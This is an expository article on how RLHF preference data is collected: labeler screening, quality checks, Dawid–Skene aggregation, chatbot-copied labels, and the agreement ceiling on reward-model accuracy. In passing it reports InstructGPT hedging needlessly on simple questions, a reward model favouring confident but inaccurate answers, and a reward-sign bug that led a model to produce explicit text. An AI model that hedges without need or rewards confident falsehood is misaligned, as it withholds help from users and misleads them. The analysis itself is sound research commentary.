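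The new rules covered cases that labelers could hardly have decided on their own. For example, under the guidelines, a false account of a news event counts as safe if the error has no bearing on ethics, law or safety. The helpfulness ranking ignores legality and morality, so a more detailed plan for a crime counts as more helpful. Labelers who follow these rules will agree more often, but partly because they are answering a narrower question than before.

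The 88–92% figure also can't be compared with OpenAI's. It comes from checks on samples of finished work that the company's quality team had already reviewed, and the researchers accepted a batch only if it reached 90%. If the checks counted each of the 14 categories separately, most of the agreement would be on harms that were obviously absent.

In the larger version of the dataset, labelers agreed with each other on 81.7% of safety labels (kappa about 0.63), but on only 62.4% of preferences for helpfulness (about 0.25) and 60.9% for harmlessness (about 0.22). The redesigned task seems to have given labelers a fairly reliable definition of "safe" without making them much more consistent about which of two answers is better.

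Ji and colleagues had no direct contact with the labelers, so researchers and labelers don't have to share a chat room. But they did discuss labelers' questions with the company almost daily in April and May. In 2019, the researchers had also relied on a company to pass on their standard, but without such frequent checks.

Some newer projects use parts of the 2020 procedure, such as the practice pairs that Lv and colleagues gave their raters and the group discussions in the training for WritingPreferenceBench. These are research datasets, so they are not evidence of how the companies behind today's leading chatbots train their labelers.

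### Whether labelers only learn to imitate the researchers

The 2020 project hired labelers partly for agreeing with the researchers, corrected them when they disagreed, and dismissed those who agreed least. One could object that high researcher–labeler agreement then shows only that the labelers successfully imitated the researchers.

For the Reddit summaries, the labelers were largely meant to imitate the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment and hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. The 77% agreement is evidence that they succeeded in delegating the work, but it does not independently confirm that their standard is a good one.

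They thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but warned that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard for tasks where people may disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they recommended that people affected by the technology help define good behavior and work as labelers.

InstructGPT shows how a researcher's preference can reach users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the model hedged too much on simple questions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging because they had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Higher researcher–labeler agreement would not have fixed this, because the labelers were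 doing what the researchers had asked.

OpenAI also hired a separate group of labelers for InstructGPT from the same companies, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened labelers. The ± figures are 95% intervals, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

This shows that people can agree with each other fairly often without being selected for thinking like the researchers. But it doesn't show how often they agreed with the researchers, and people can agree because they share a shortcut, as the 2019 labelers did. The two groups may also have judged different pairs. The unscreened labelers only evaluated finished models, which probably gave them more pairs with an obvious winner.

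The unscreened labelers also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, an earlier model without this training, at about the same rate as the screened ones. This is better evidence against the objection, because people outside the original team liked what it had taught the model. But the test is still rather easy, because labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time in direct comparisons. With a gap that large, people with quite different tastes could reach the same verdict, and a subtle preference that the researchers had taught would be unlikely to change the result.

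In another experiment, the researchers split the labelers who had produced the training data into five groups. They trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of the choices made by labelers they had trained on, and 69.6 ± 0.9% of those made by labelers in the group left out.

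Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the reward models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance (19.6 of 22.4 points) when tested on new labelers. They had therefore learned mostly what the labelers had in common.

But all five groups had passed the same screening, read the same instructions and could use the same chat room. If the researchers had taught everyone to like hedging, a reward model trained on four groups would predict that preference in the fifth. The experiment can detect overfitting to particular labelers, but not a bias the whole team shares. A better test would use people who had never seen the instructions, preferably the model's intended users.

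Nakano and colleagues worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real readers want, so for one evaluation they hired new contractors and gave them minimal instructions. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. This suggests that the model's training produced answers that also appeal to people other than the original labelers. However, the original labelers did not judge the same pairs, so we do not know how often the two groups would have disagreed.

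At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, largely letting crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose which workers to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated the workers' conversations with the chatbot were, and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be as valuable as a smaller, more closely supervised one.

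The crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, for a kappa of 0.26. The estimate is based on about 320 comparisons, so its standard error is just under 3 points. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. But they had left out comparisons where the crowd worker had only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement.

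The labels were still of some use despite the low agreement. The largest reward model, trained on the crowd workers' choices, matched the researchers' judgments slightly more often than the workers did. This would make sense if many of the workers' disagreements with the researchers came from mistakes, which tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, rather than from a criterion the workers shared. The model's advantage was slight, so the workers may also have applied somewhat different standards.

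The reward model also chose the intended answer 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic's researchers had written, compared with an average of 75% for people in another project. The crowd workers had therefore taught the model much of what the researchers wanted, even though they had not learned to imitate the researchers.

Honesty was the main exception. The researchers told crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The reward model's most confident mistakes on the test were similar. In the worst case, it scored a detailed but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. The researchers had written both answers themselves, so the example may be unlike anything in the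 model's training data. Still, it suggests that closer supervision is most useful when labelers are likely to overlook a quality the researchers care about.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labelers often have no preferences of their own for the training to replace, contrary to what the objection assumes. They draw on research from the 1960s in which people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no stable opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people form a preference on the spot, so their answer depends on which considerations the question brings to mind.

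When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, so we cannot attribute all of these changes to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. Their argument applies more to value-laden questions than to a choice between a clear summary and a confusing one.

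A labeler who has no settled view takes one from the researchers' feedback. This may be harmless when the researchers are explaining what they mean by a faithful summary, but it is more worrying when labelers judge how a chatbot should discuss gun control, because readers could mistake agreement after training for public consensus when it reflects the researchers' position.

Having labelers judge the same pairs more than once, before they see any instructions or feedback, can also help show whether training would replace a real preference. If they repeat their choices but often disagree with the researchers, it would, and the researchers should find out what that preference is. If their choices keep changing, even on pairs that are not close, there may be little preference to replace. High agreement after training would then show that the labelers had learned the researchers' rule, but not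 what other people prefer.

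## Checking raters while data is being collected

Labelers who have learned the researchers' standard can still get tired, rush, or gradually change how they judge, so projects keep checking their work during data collection. The usual checks are hidden test items, a shared pool of comparisons, repeated items, time per item, and review by a second labeler. None of them detects every kind of bad label, and most need more items than one might expect.

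### What each check can detect

A hidden test item looks like an ordinary comparison but has a known answer. In the 2019 project, Scale AI took the answers from comparisons on which its trusted labelers agreed. People agree most often on pairs with an obvious winner, so these items were probably easier than average. A labeler who fails many of them is probably not reading, but one who passes may still judge close pairs badly or share the trusted labelers' bad habits.

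A shared pool is a set of ordinary comparisons, including hard ones, that go to several labelers. In Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 project, most comparisons went to one person, but 10–20% of each labeler's work came from a shared pool. The researchers called the resulting agreement rates "crude measures of quality". A labeler with a low rate judges differently from the group, which is a problem only if the group is right.

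Giving a labeler the same item twice tests their consistency without an answer key and without penalizing unusual taste. But a labeler who always picks the longer output will also pass this test.

A very short time on an item can show that a labeler did not read the texts. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed chatbot-written answers, 28 counted unusually fast completion as a sign. A normal time is weaker evidence of care, because a labeler can leave the page open and then guess.

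Review by a second labeler catches many mistakes, but it also raises false alarms. Suppose two labelers each pick the better output 84% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will disagree on 27% of comparisons, and the reviewer will be wrong in half of those cases, so the project needs a third opinion. On about 3% of comparisons both will be wrong, and the review will miss the error.

The reviewer should not see the first rater's answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) showed some of their 410 annotators labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but they adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. A reviewer may defer less to a colleague than to a model, but approving an answer is still easier than working one out.

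### How many items it takes to judge a labeler

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, offer a simple model of carelessness. A labeler judges a share η of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. The chance of passing one check is then

pass rate = (1 + cη) / 2

For a check against an expert, c is the kappa a fully careful labeler would reach with that expert. For a repeated item, c is the kappa between a careful labeler's first and second answers. The same formula works for hidden test items.

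Suppose we want to distinguish a fully careful labeler from one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons (η = 0.8), with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The pass rates in the second column are assumptions, except for two: 73% is a typical agreement rate from the 2020 project, and 68% is how often the ten people who judged chatbot responses again after three days gave the same answer.

| Check | Careful labeler passes | Labeler who guesses on a fifth passes | Items needed |
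|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hidden items | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
| Repeated items, fairly stable choices | 90% | 82% | about 200 |
| Agreement with a researcher | 73% | 68% | about 1,050 |
| Repeated items, unstable choices | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |

Agreement with a researcher is an inefficient test of carelessness because careful people also disagree on close calls. Liu and colleagues estimated that even an ideal inspector who knew how the whole population would vote on every pair would need 100 to 500 checks per labeler on three existing preference datasets. The number was much lower on a fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. They point out that a company that can afford to have experts check several hundred labels per person every week could have the experts do the labeling instead.

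Liu and colleagues recommend repeating items instead of comparing labelers with an expert, on the assumption, which they consider natural, that careful labelers agree with themselves more reliably than with the expert. The ten people who saw repeated items gave the same answer 68% of the time, which suggests that this assumption does not always hold, although some of them may have been careless.

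Small samples are even less useful for ranking labelers. At 73% agreement, the standard error is about 4.4 points for 100 shared items and 2.2 for 400. If 20 equally good labelers each have a long-run agreement rate of 73%, their scores will typically range from about 65% to 81% after 100 shared items each, and from about 69% to 77% after 400. If 10–20% of the work comes from the shared pool, each labeler has to complete 2,000 to 4,000 comparisons to reach 400 shared ones.

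The risk of failing by chance also grows with repeated testing. If a project dismisses anyone who scores below 65% on a 100-item test, a labeler with a long-run rate of 73% has about a 3% chance of failing each test. Over twelve weekly tests, the chance of failing at least once is about 30%.

A project can judge a low score more safely by combining it with what it knows about its other labelers. If the average is 73% and labelers' long-run rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best estimate of the long-run rate for someone who scores 64% on 100 items is about 70%, because most of the shortfall is probably bad luck. So before dismissing this labeler, the project has good reason to give them more shared items or to read the disagreements.

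### How a good labeler can look poor

Comparisons of labelers, like comparisons of datasets, can be distorted when the mix of hard and easy pairs differs, and the better labeler can even look worse. Suppose Ana agrees with the researchers on 70% of hard pairs and 85% of easy ones, while Ben agrees on 65% and 80%. Ana is better on both, but if 80% of her pairs are hard and only 20% of Ben's are, her overall rate is 73% and his is 77%.

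This can easily happen when a project lasts for months. The 2020 labelers seem to have agreed with each other less when comparing summaries from preference-trained models, which entered the dataset later. A labeler who joined late would have seen more of these comparisons and could have looked worse for that reason alone.

A labeler can look less reliable just because they were given harder items. Random assignment within each batch largely solves this problem, as does comparing labelers on the same shared items. A project can also try to predict which items are hard by checking where language models disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers classified texts. Two labels for the same text were 14 percentage points more likely to differ on the texts where language models disagreed most than on those where they agreed most. Classifying texts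 differs from comparing outputs, so a project would need to test whether this works for preferences too.

### Estimating error rates and true labels together

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' error rates without an answer key. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they were trying to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers.

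The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one unobserved true answer. It describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each possible true answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states the model's central assumption, which is that raters' responses are independent given the true answer.

An algorithm fits the model by repeating two steps. It estimates each rater's error rates from its current guesses about the true answers, then uses those rates to improve the guesses.

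In an invented example, three raters judge the same 100 pairs. The software shuffles the outputs, so raters should make errors about equally often whether A or B is better, and a single accuracy figure for each rater can replace their confusion matrix. We start by setting the probability that an answer is right to its share of the votes, so when two raters outvote the third, the majority answer starts at 2/3.

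A rater's accuracy is the average probability that their answers are right. All three raters agree on 39 pairs, rater 3 is alone on 27, rater 2 on 19, and rater 1 on 15. For rater 1 this gives

(39 × 1 + 27 × 2/3 + 19 × 2/3 + 15 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.747

The same calculation gives 0.733 for rater 2 and 0.707 for rater 3. We then use these values to update the answers. When rater 3 disagrees with the other two, the votes have probability 0.747 × 0.733 × 0.293 = 0.160 if the majority is right, and 0.253 × 0.267 × 0.707 = 0.048 if rater 3 is right. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.160 / (0.160 + 0.048), or 77%.

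| Votes | Pairs | Majority right: start | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 39 | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Rater 3 alone | 27 | 67% | 77% | 93% |
| Rater 2 alone | 19 | 67% | 72% | 85% |
| Rater 1 alone | 15 | 67% | 69% | 28% |

If we keep repeating the two steps, the accuracies settle at 90%, 70% and 60%, and we end up using rater 1's label for the 15 pairs on which the other two outvoted them. This happens because raters 2 and 3 agree with each other on only 54% of pairs, barely more than chance, but agree with rater 1 on 66% and 58% respectively.

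The method fails when most raters share an error. Suppose two of the hurried labelers from the earlier invented example, who favor detail even when it is false, label with a careful rater who always picks the faithful summary. The method starts from the majority vote, which the hurried labelers usually win, so it estimates their accuracy at 95% and the careful rater's at 20%. It then counts the careful rater's choice as evidence for the other summary. More labels from the same people would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

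The method also assumes that each comparison has one true answer, which fits preference data poorly. If 60% of readers like plain prose and 40% like ornate prose, the method may treat the second group as inaccurate. It estimates rater accuracy from overlapping labels, so in a project that collects one label for most comparisons, nearly all the information about raters comes from the shared pool.

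Item difficulty can also distort the estimates. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the probability of a correct label is σ(ability × easiness), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when easiness is 1, but only 60% of the time when it is 0.2. A wrong answer on a hard pair therefore lowers the rater's estimated ability less than one on an easy pair. However, GLAD has to estimate the easiness of every item, which is hard to do from two or three votes.

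### Labeler drift

Even labelers who agree well with each other can change their standard over time, as new people join and experienced ones develop habits. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare a summary from their imitation-trained model with the human-written one in most batches. If labelers began to prefer one kind of summary more often, their criteria had probably changed. The preference rate stayed fairly constant, within the noise.

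This result is more reassuring the more comparisons it is based on, but they do not report the number. With 100 comparisons per batch and a preference rate near 50%, the difference between two batches has a standard error of about 7 points, so a real change of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

The comparison also has to stay the same. The 2020 project went through four generations of imitation-trained models, and a better model would raise the preference rate even if the labelers had not changed. Saving a set of summaries at the start and drawing from it throughout is cleaner.

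A stable rate doesn't rule out drift. Half the team might become stricter about accuracy while the other half becomes more tolerant, leaving the average unchanged. Labelers might also change how they judge problems that these summaries rarely have. And a bias present from the first batch won't show up as a change.

### Why batches are easier to repair

The 2019 project had a fairly sophisticated system for testing labelers, but live data collection undermined it. Ziegler and colleagues report that Scale AI mixed hidden benchmark items with real work and kept a running estimate, called a "confidence model", of how well each labeler did on them. A labeler's chance of getting a benchmark item depended partly on this estimate, and Scale filtered out freelancers who did badly.

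The benchmark items all came from the initial language model. At first, labelers could not tell them from real work, but as the model trained, its new summaries looked different and the old ones became recognizable. A labeler could then take care over the test items and rush the rest. Even an honest labeler's score measured performance on a kind of summary that no longer needed judging.

Removing a poor labeler's choices after the reward model had trained on them could only partly fix the problem. The researchers trained each new version of the reward model afresh on all the labels so far, so they could in principle have left out bad ones at the next retraining. By then, however, the language model had already been learning from scores that those labels had influenced.

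When data is collected in batches, researchers can use the time before the next training run to draw fresh test items from the current model, wait until each labeler has done enough shared comparisons, and send doubtful comparisons to someone else. If several labelers have misread the instructions, the researchers can correct them and have the affected pairs judged again. They can also delete a weak labeler's work, though this does not necessarily improve the reward model.

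Labelers can also report problems themselves. During one of the 2019 experiments, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce only that kind of text. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run that has gone wrong. The labeling website for the 2020 project at least let labelers report concerns about a question.

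Checking raters adds to the cost of a dataset, and checking them late can add more. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, and the researchers had to discard the work of 23 out of 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Ziegler and colleagues warn that in a short project, test items and discarded work can easily outnumber the labels researchers use. The burden is smaller when a company keeps employing the good labelers it has found.

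### Paying for careful work

Hourly pay, as in the 2020 project, gives labelers less reason to rush but does not reward careful work. A project could add a bonus based on labelers' results on the checks.

Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to the average check result. In their model, labelers find care tiring and dislike uncertain income, and the company sees only the results of the checks. They calculate how much the company loses by not being able to observe care directly. With n checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a fixed bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a fixed bonus.

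A fixed bonus mainly motivates labelers near the threshold, and whether they earn it often depends on luck. If the bonus requires 85 matching answers on 100 repeated items, a careful labeler who repeats 90% of choices earns it 96% of the time. A labeler who guesses on a fifth of comparisons still earns it about a quarter of the time.

An earlier analysis by Frick and others favored fixed bonuses, but it assumed that people choose among a limited number of effort levels. Liu and colleagues let effort vary continuously, which seems more realistic for labeling. Their result is mathematical, and they did not test it by paying labelers under the two schemes.

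Paying for consistency is also risky in practice. In the model, careless people guess at random, but real labelers could earn a perfect consistency score by always choosing the longer output. The bonus might therefore lead them to use shortcuts that repeated items can't detect. A project that pays such a bonus should also use hidden items on which the obvious shortcuts give the wrong answer.

### Labels produced with chatbots

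A labeler can also paste both outputs into a chatbot and copy its choice. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. They also cite a later survey in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. In their own survey, 44 of the 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience had noticed answers produced with language models.

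Direct observation gives a much lower figure. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they used it for only 1.0% of submissions, with no detectable increase over time.

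These figures are compatible. If 1% of submissions involve a chatbot and cases are independent, a researcher who collects 100 submissions has a 63% chance of getting at least one that does. People also use chatbots more for some tasks than others, and the 2023 estimate came from people who were summarizing text.

The 1% could be too low, because most of the workers also used other chatbots, and the researchers did not have those histories. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. The submissions came from general research studies, and people who compare long texts for hours every day may behave differently.

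Five percent of the workers produced 64% of the affected submissions, so in a small labeling team, one person could be responsible for most of the copied labels. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's optional detector does not check because it covers only open-ended questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the affected submissions for payment. They also paid for all 60 reviewed submissions in which the study's instructions had clearly prohibited AI.

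Time limits may not help much. Chatbot use was more common in submissions that took longer, although that may only be because longer studies give people more opportunities.

Copied labels are a serious problem for checks based on agreement, because people who copy the same chatbot share its mistakes. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested this on MultiPref by replacing some of its labelers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. In each trial, each of these three types made up between 0 and 20% of the labelers.

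The researchers then measured how often each method scored a real labeler above a cheater, where 50% is chance. The Dawid–Skene method averaged 68%, but its rate was 41% or less in the worst tenth of trials. It often did better without chatbot copiers.

To detect labelers who copy a chatbot's answers, Zhang and colleagues propose getting the chatbot's answers, grouping the pairs by those answers, and measuring labelers' agreement within each group. Suppose the chatbot prefers A on 500 pairs. Two labelers who copied it will show little agreement beyond chance within those 500, because their answers hardly vary. Agreement will tend to be higher between labelers who read the texts, because they tend to depart from the chatbot on the same pairs. The method ranked real labelers above cheaters 85% of the time on average, and more than 77% of the time in 90% of trials.

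That test favored the method because the researchers consulted the same model that the simulated cheaters had copied. When they compared different models, one chatbot's answers often failed to explain much of the link between another's answers and human choices. The models are also old. If newer ones predict human preferences better, honest labelers will disagree with them less often and will be harder to distinguish from labelers who copy.

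## How far disagreement limits reward-model accuracy

Even honest and careful labelers disagree about some pairs, which limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) argue in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that this limit is not the human agreement rate. Many researchers assume it is, and conclude that if two raters agree on 73% of pairs, no model can match a rater more than 73% of the time. Richie and colleagues found this claim in widely cited papers, university lectures and slides by a well-known textbook's authors.

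A reward model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that, for every pair of outputs, 84% of raters prefer the same one. Two randomly chosen raters then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always picks the more popular output agrees with a randomly chosen rater 84% of the time. The model's rate is higher because it never picks the less popular output, which either of the two raters might do.

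### Deriving the ceiling

Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks the first output in a pair. As before, two raters agree on the pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². The agreement rate is the average over all pairs, which we write as E:

a = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

The best possible predictor knows p for every pair and always picks the more popular output. Its accuracy against one new rater's label is the accuracy ceiling:

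C = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

The two are easier to compare if we use the margin d = |2p − 1|, which is the gap between the two outputs' vote shares. The margin is 0 for an even split, 0.68 for a split of 84 to 16, and 1 when everyone agrees. Substituting it gives

a = (1 + E[d²]) / 2 and C = (1 + E[d]) / 2

Because d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate. For the upper limit, we use the fact that the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. This means that E[d] is at most the square root of E[d²], which is √(2a − 1). Therefore

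a ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For a = 0.73, the square root is 0.68 and the ceiling lies between 73% and 84%.

| Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The ceiling on reward-model accuracy equals the agreement rate only if raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. In that case, 73% agreement would mean they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Any good predictor would get all of the unanimous pairs and half of the split ones right, for a total of 73%. Knowing how the whole population would vote wouldn't help, because neither output in a split pair is more popular.

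The ceiling is highest when every pair is equally noisy, as in the example with 84% on each. Real datasets fall somewhere in between. For example, if margins were spread evenly from 0 to 1, agreement would be 67% and the ceiling 75%.

We can't tell from the agreement rate alone where a dataset falls in the range, but collecting four votes per pair helps. With 73% agreement, we would expect two-against-two splits on 20% of pairs if the dataset is a mix of certain pairs and coin flips, but on only 11% if every pair is equally noisy. Three votes per pair don't help, because the share of pairs with unanimous votes always equals 1 − 1.5(1 − a), where a is the agreement rate.

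### What the range assumes

The derivation treats labels as independent choices by raters from one pool. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses a similar model, in which each item has a probability that an annotator labels it positive. It explicitly assumes that the annotators represent the population.

Raters who confer or copy the same chatbot break the independence assumption. They agree more often than p² + (1 − p)², so using their agreement rate in the formula gives a range that is too high for raters working alone. The range can also be wrong if the test labels come from different people, or if a project drops ties when measuring agreement but not when testing the model.

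A pool may also contain groups with different tastes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that in two datasets with repeated annotations, disagreement often took the form of clusters or opposing camps rather than small fluctuations around an average. The formula still holds if we draw raters at random from the whole pool, but only for a model that gives everyone the same answer. Suppose 60% of readers always choose the plainer story and 40% always choose the more ornate one. Two random readers agree 52% of the time and the ceiling is 60%, but a model given each reader's taste could be right every time.

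Some researchers are suspicious of any model that beats human agreement. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a classifier that does better than a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset. This could happen if the same few people labeled both the training and test data, since the classifier could learn their habits. It is much less likely with new raters, because the classifier can't predict their random errors. Even then, a high score shows only that the model predicts the raters' choices well. If most raters make the same error, the model that best predicts their choices will make it too.

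### Simulated annotators

Richie and colleagues tested the claim with simulated data. Each item had a single number x drawn from a bell curve, and two annotators labeled items as positive or negative. The chance of a positive label was σ(x), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Each annotator labeled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labeled the 100 test items. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the combined labels and repeated the experiment 100 times.

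The annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, while the classifier agreed with them at about 0.35. Positive and negative labels were about equally common, so these values correspond to 58% agreement and 67 to 68% accuracy. The formula gives a ceiling between 58% and 70%, so the classifier was close to the highest accuracy possible.

In a second experiment, they made the simulation more realistic by varying four things:

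- how much the annotators differed in their readiness to give a positive label
- how consistently each annotator applied their own standard
- how strongly the annotators relied on a second number that the classifier could not see
- whether the classifier's own answers included random noise

The classifier beat the annotators' agreement rate in 46 of 54 combinations. In one combination that the researchers consider realistic, the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and differed slightly in strictness, and the classifier lacked some of the information they used. Differences between the annotators improved the classifier's performance relative to their agreement rate, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

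All eight failures occurred when the classifier lacked the second number, and seven of them also involved noisy answers. A reward model that cannot recognize a false claim is at a similar disadvantage if raters notice and penalize such claims. The researchers chose settings that would produce both successes and failures, so 46 out of 54 is not an estimate of how often real models beat human agreement. They cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that beat human agreement on tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes.

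Richie and colleagues suggest that the claim persists partly because agreement and model performance tend to rise together. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of marking noun phrases in sentences, provides an example. Seven annotators scored between 84 and 93 out of 100 against an existing answer key, and a system trained on one annotator's labels usually scored about as well as that annotator. The study treats the annotator's score as effectively an upper bound. That is reasonable for consistent mistakes, since the system will learn them. But random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, so a system can be more accurate than the person who trained it.

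### Reward models and labelers on the same summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on four kinds of pairs. Each ± figure is one standard error, and the last column gives the formula's result for the agreement rate between labelers.

| Pairs of summaries | Two labelers | Reward model and labeler | Ceiling range |
|---|---|---|---|
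| Reddit, small imitation-trained model | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 70.8 ± 1.8% | 69–80% |
| Reddit, larger imitation-trained model | 70.8 ± 2.6% | 69.7 ± 1.1% | 71–82% |
| Reddit, larger preference-trained model | 60.4 ± 5.9% | 62.3 ± 2.1% | 60–73% |
| News articles | 66.9 ± 4.3% | 66.5 ± 1.3% | 67–79% |

The reward model agreed with labelers slightly more often than labelers agreed with each other on two of the four sets, and slightly less often on the other two. All four differences are within sampling error, so the reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. The same is true of InstructGPT, whose reward models predicted labelers' choices correctly 72.4% of the time, while the labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

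These models may still have had room to improve. On news articles, an accuracy of 66.5% is nearly perfect if the ceiling is the 66.9% agreement rate, but the ceiling could be as high as 79% at that agreement rate. It could be higher still, because the standard error is 4.3 points and the true agreement rate might be about 75%.

We can narrow the range for the first set because Stiennon and colleagues also used panels of at least three labelers to predict another labeler's choice. The panels were right 74.4 ± 2.0% of the time, so the ceiling is probably at least 74%, and the reward model was roughly 4 to 10 points below it. The result also makes it unlikely that the set is a mix of pairs on which labelers always agree and pairs on which they choose at random. With such a mix, a panel of three would be right 68.6% of the time, no better than a single labeler. If every pair were equally noisy,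 the panel would be right 74.4% of the time, which matches the observed figure. However, some panels may have been larger, and the margins of error are too wide to tell exactly where the dataset falls between these two cases.

Labeler panels predicted researchers' choices better than other researchers did, which is an even clearer example of a predictor exceeding human agreement. On summaries from the small imitation-trained model, two researchers agreed 73 ± 4% of the time, while panels of labelers matched a researcher 84.4 ± 3.3% of the time. The 11-point difference is a little over two standard errors. With 73% agreement, the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 84%, so the panels may have been close to the ceiling. The reward model matched researchers 78.0 ± 3.9% of the time, although it had learned only from labelers.

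### Edited summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model on pairs made up of a summary and a version that labelers had edited to improve it. The model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and people preferred it 84.1% of the time. An appendix gives slightly different figures, 83.7% and 85.6%. All of these figures are rates of preferring the edit, so they aren't measures of accuracy or human agreement, and they don't show how often the model and a person made the same choice on the same pair.

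Stiennon and colleagues report in their appendix that the reward model and people agreed on 76.7% of pairs of original and edited summaries. When an edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%, which the paper attributes to a bias toward longer summaries. When an edit added length, both preferred the edited version about 89% of the time.

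The reward model was well below the ceiling on this test. Someone who knew which version was edited and always chose it would match people 85.6% of the time, so the ceiling must be at least that high. The reward model matched them 76.7% of the time, about 9 points lower. That figure leaves out comparisons where people were uncertain, which should have made agreement easier.

### The research-report model

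Lv and colleagues trained a model to write a scoring guide for each research question, and a second language model used these guides to score reports. Their highest accuracy was 65.68%. They call the 71.4% agreement rate between experts a "practical upper bound" and conclude that the remaining error comes largely from ambiguous pairs rather than from the model's limited capacity.

Their data do not support this conclusion. With 71.4% agreement, the accuracy ceiling for predicting one expert's choice is between 71% and 83%. The test labels, however, are majority votes among at least three experts. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so with three experts the ceiling is between 71% and 92%, and the model could be 6 to 26 points below it. With roughly 565 test pairs, the standard error is 2 points, so even the 6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

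Ambiguity also can't explain all of the model's errors, because all three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs. A model that got these right and guessed on the rest would score 79%. The actual model scored only 65.68%. If it did no worse than guessing on the split pairs, and the test set has a typical share of unanimous pairs, it must have missed at least 23% of the unanimous ones.

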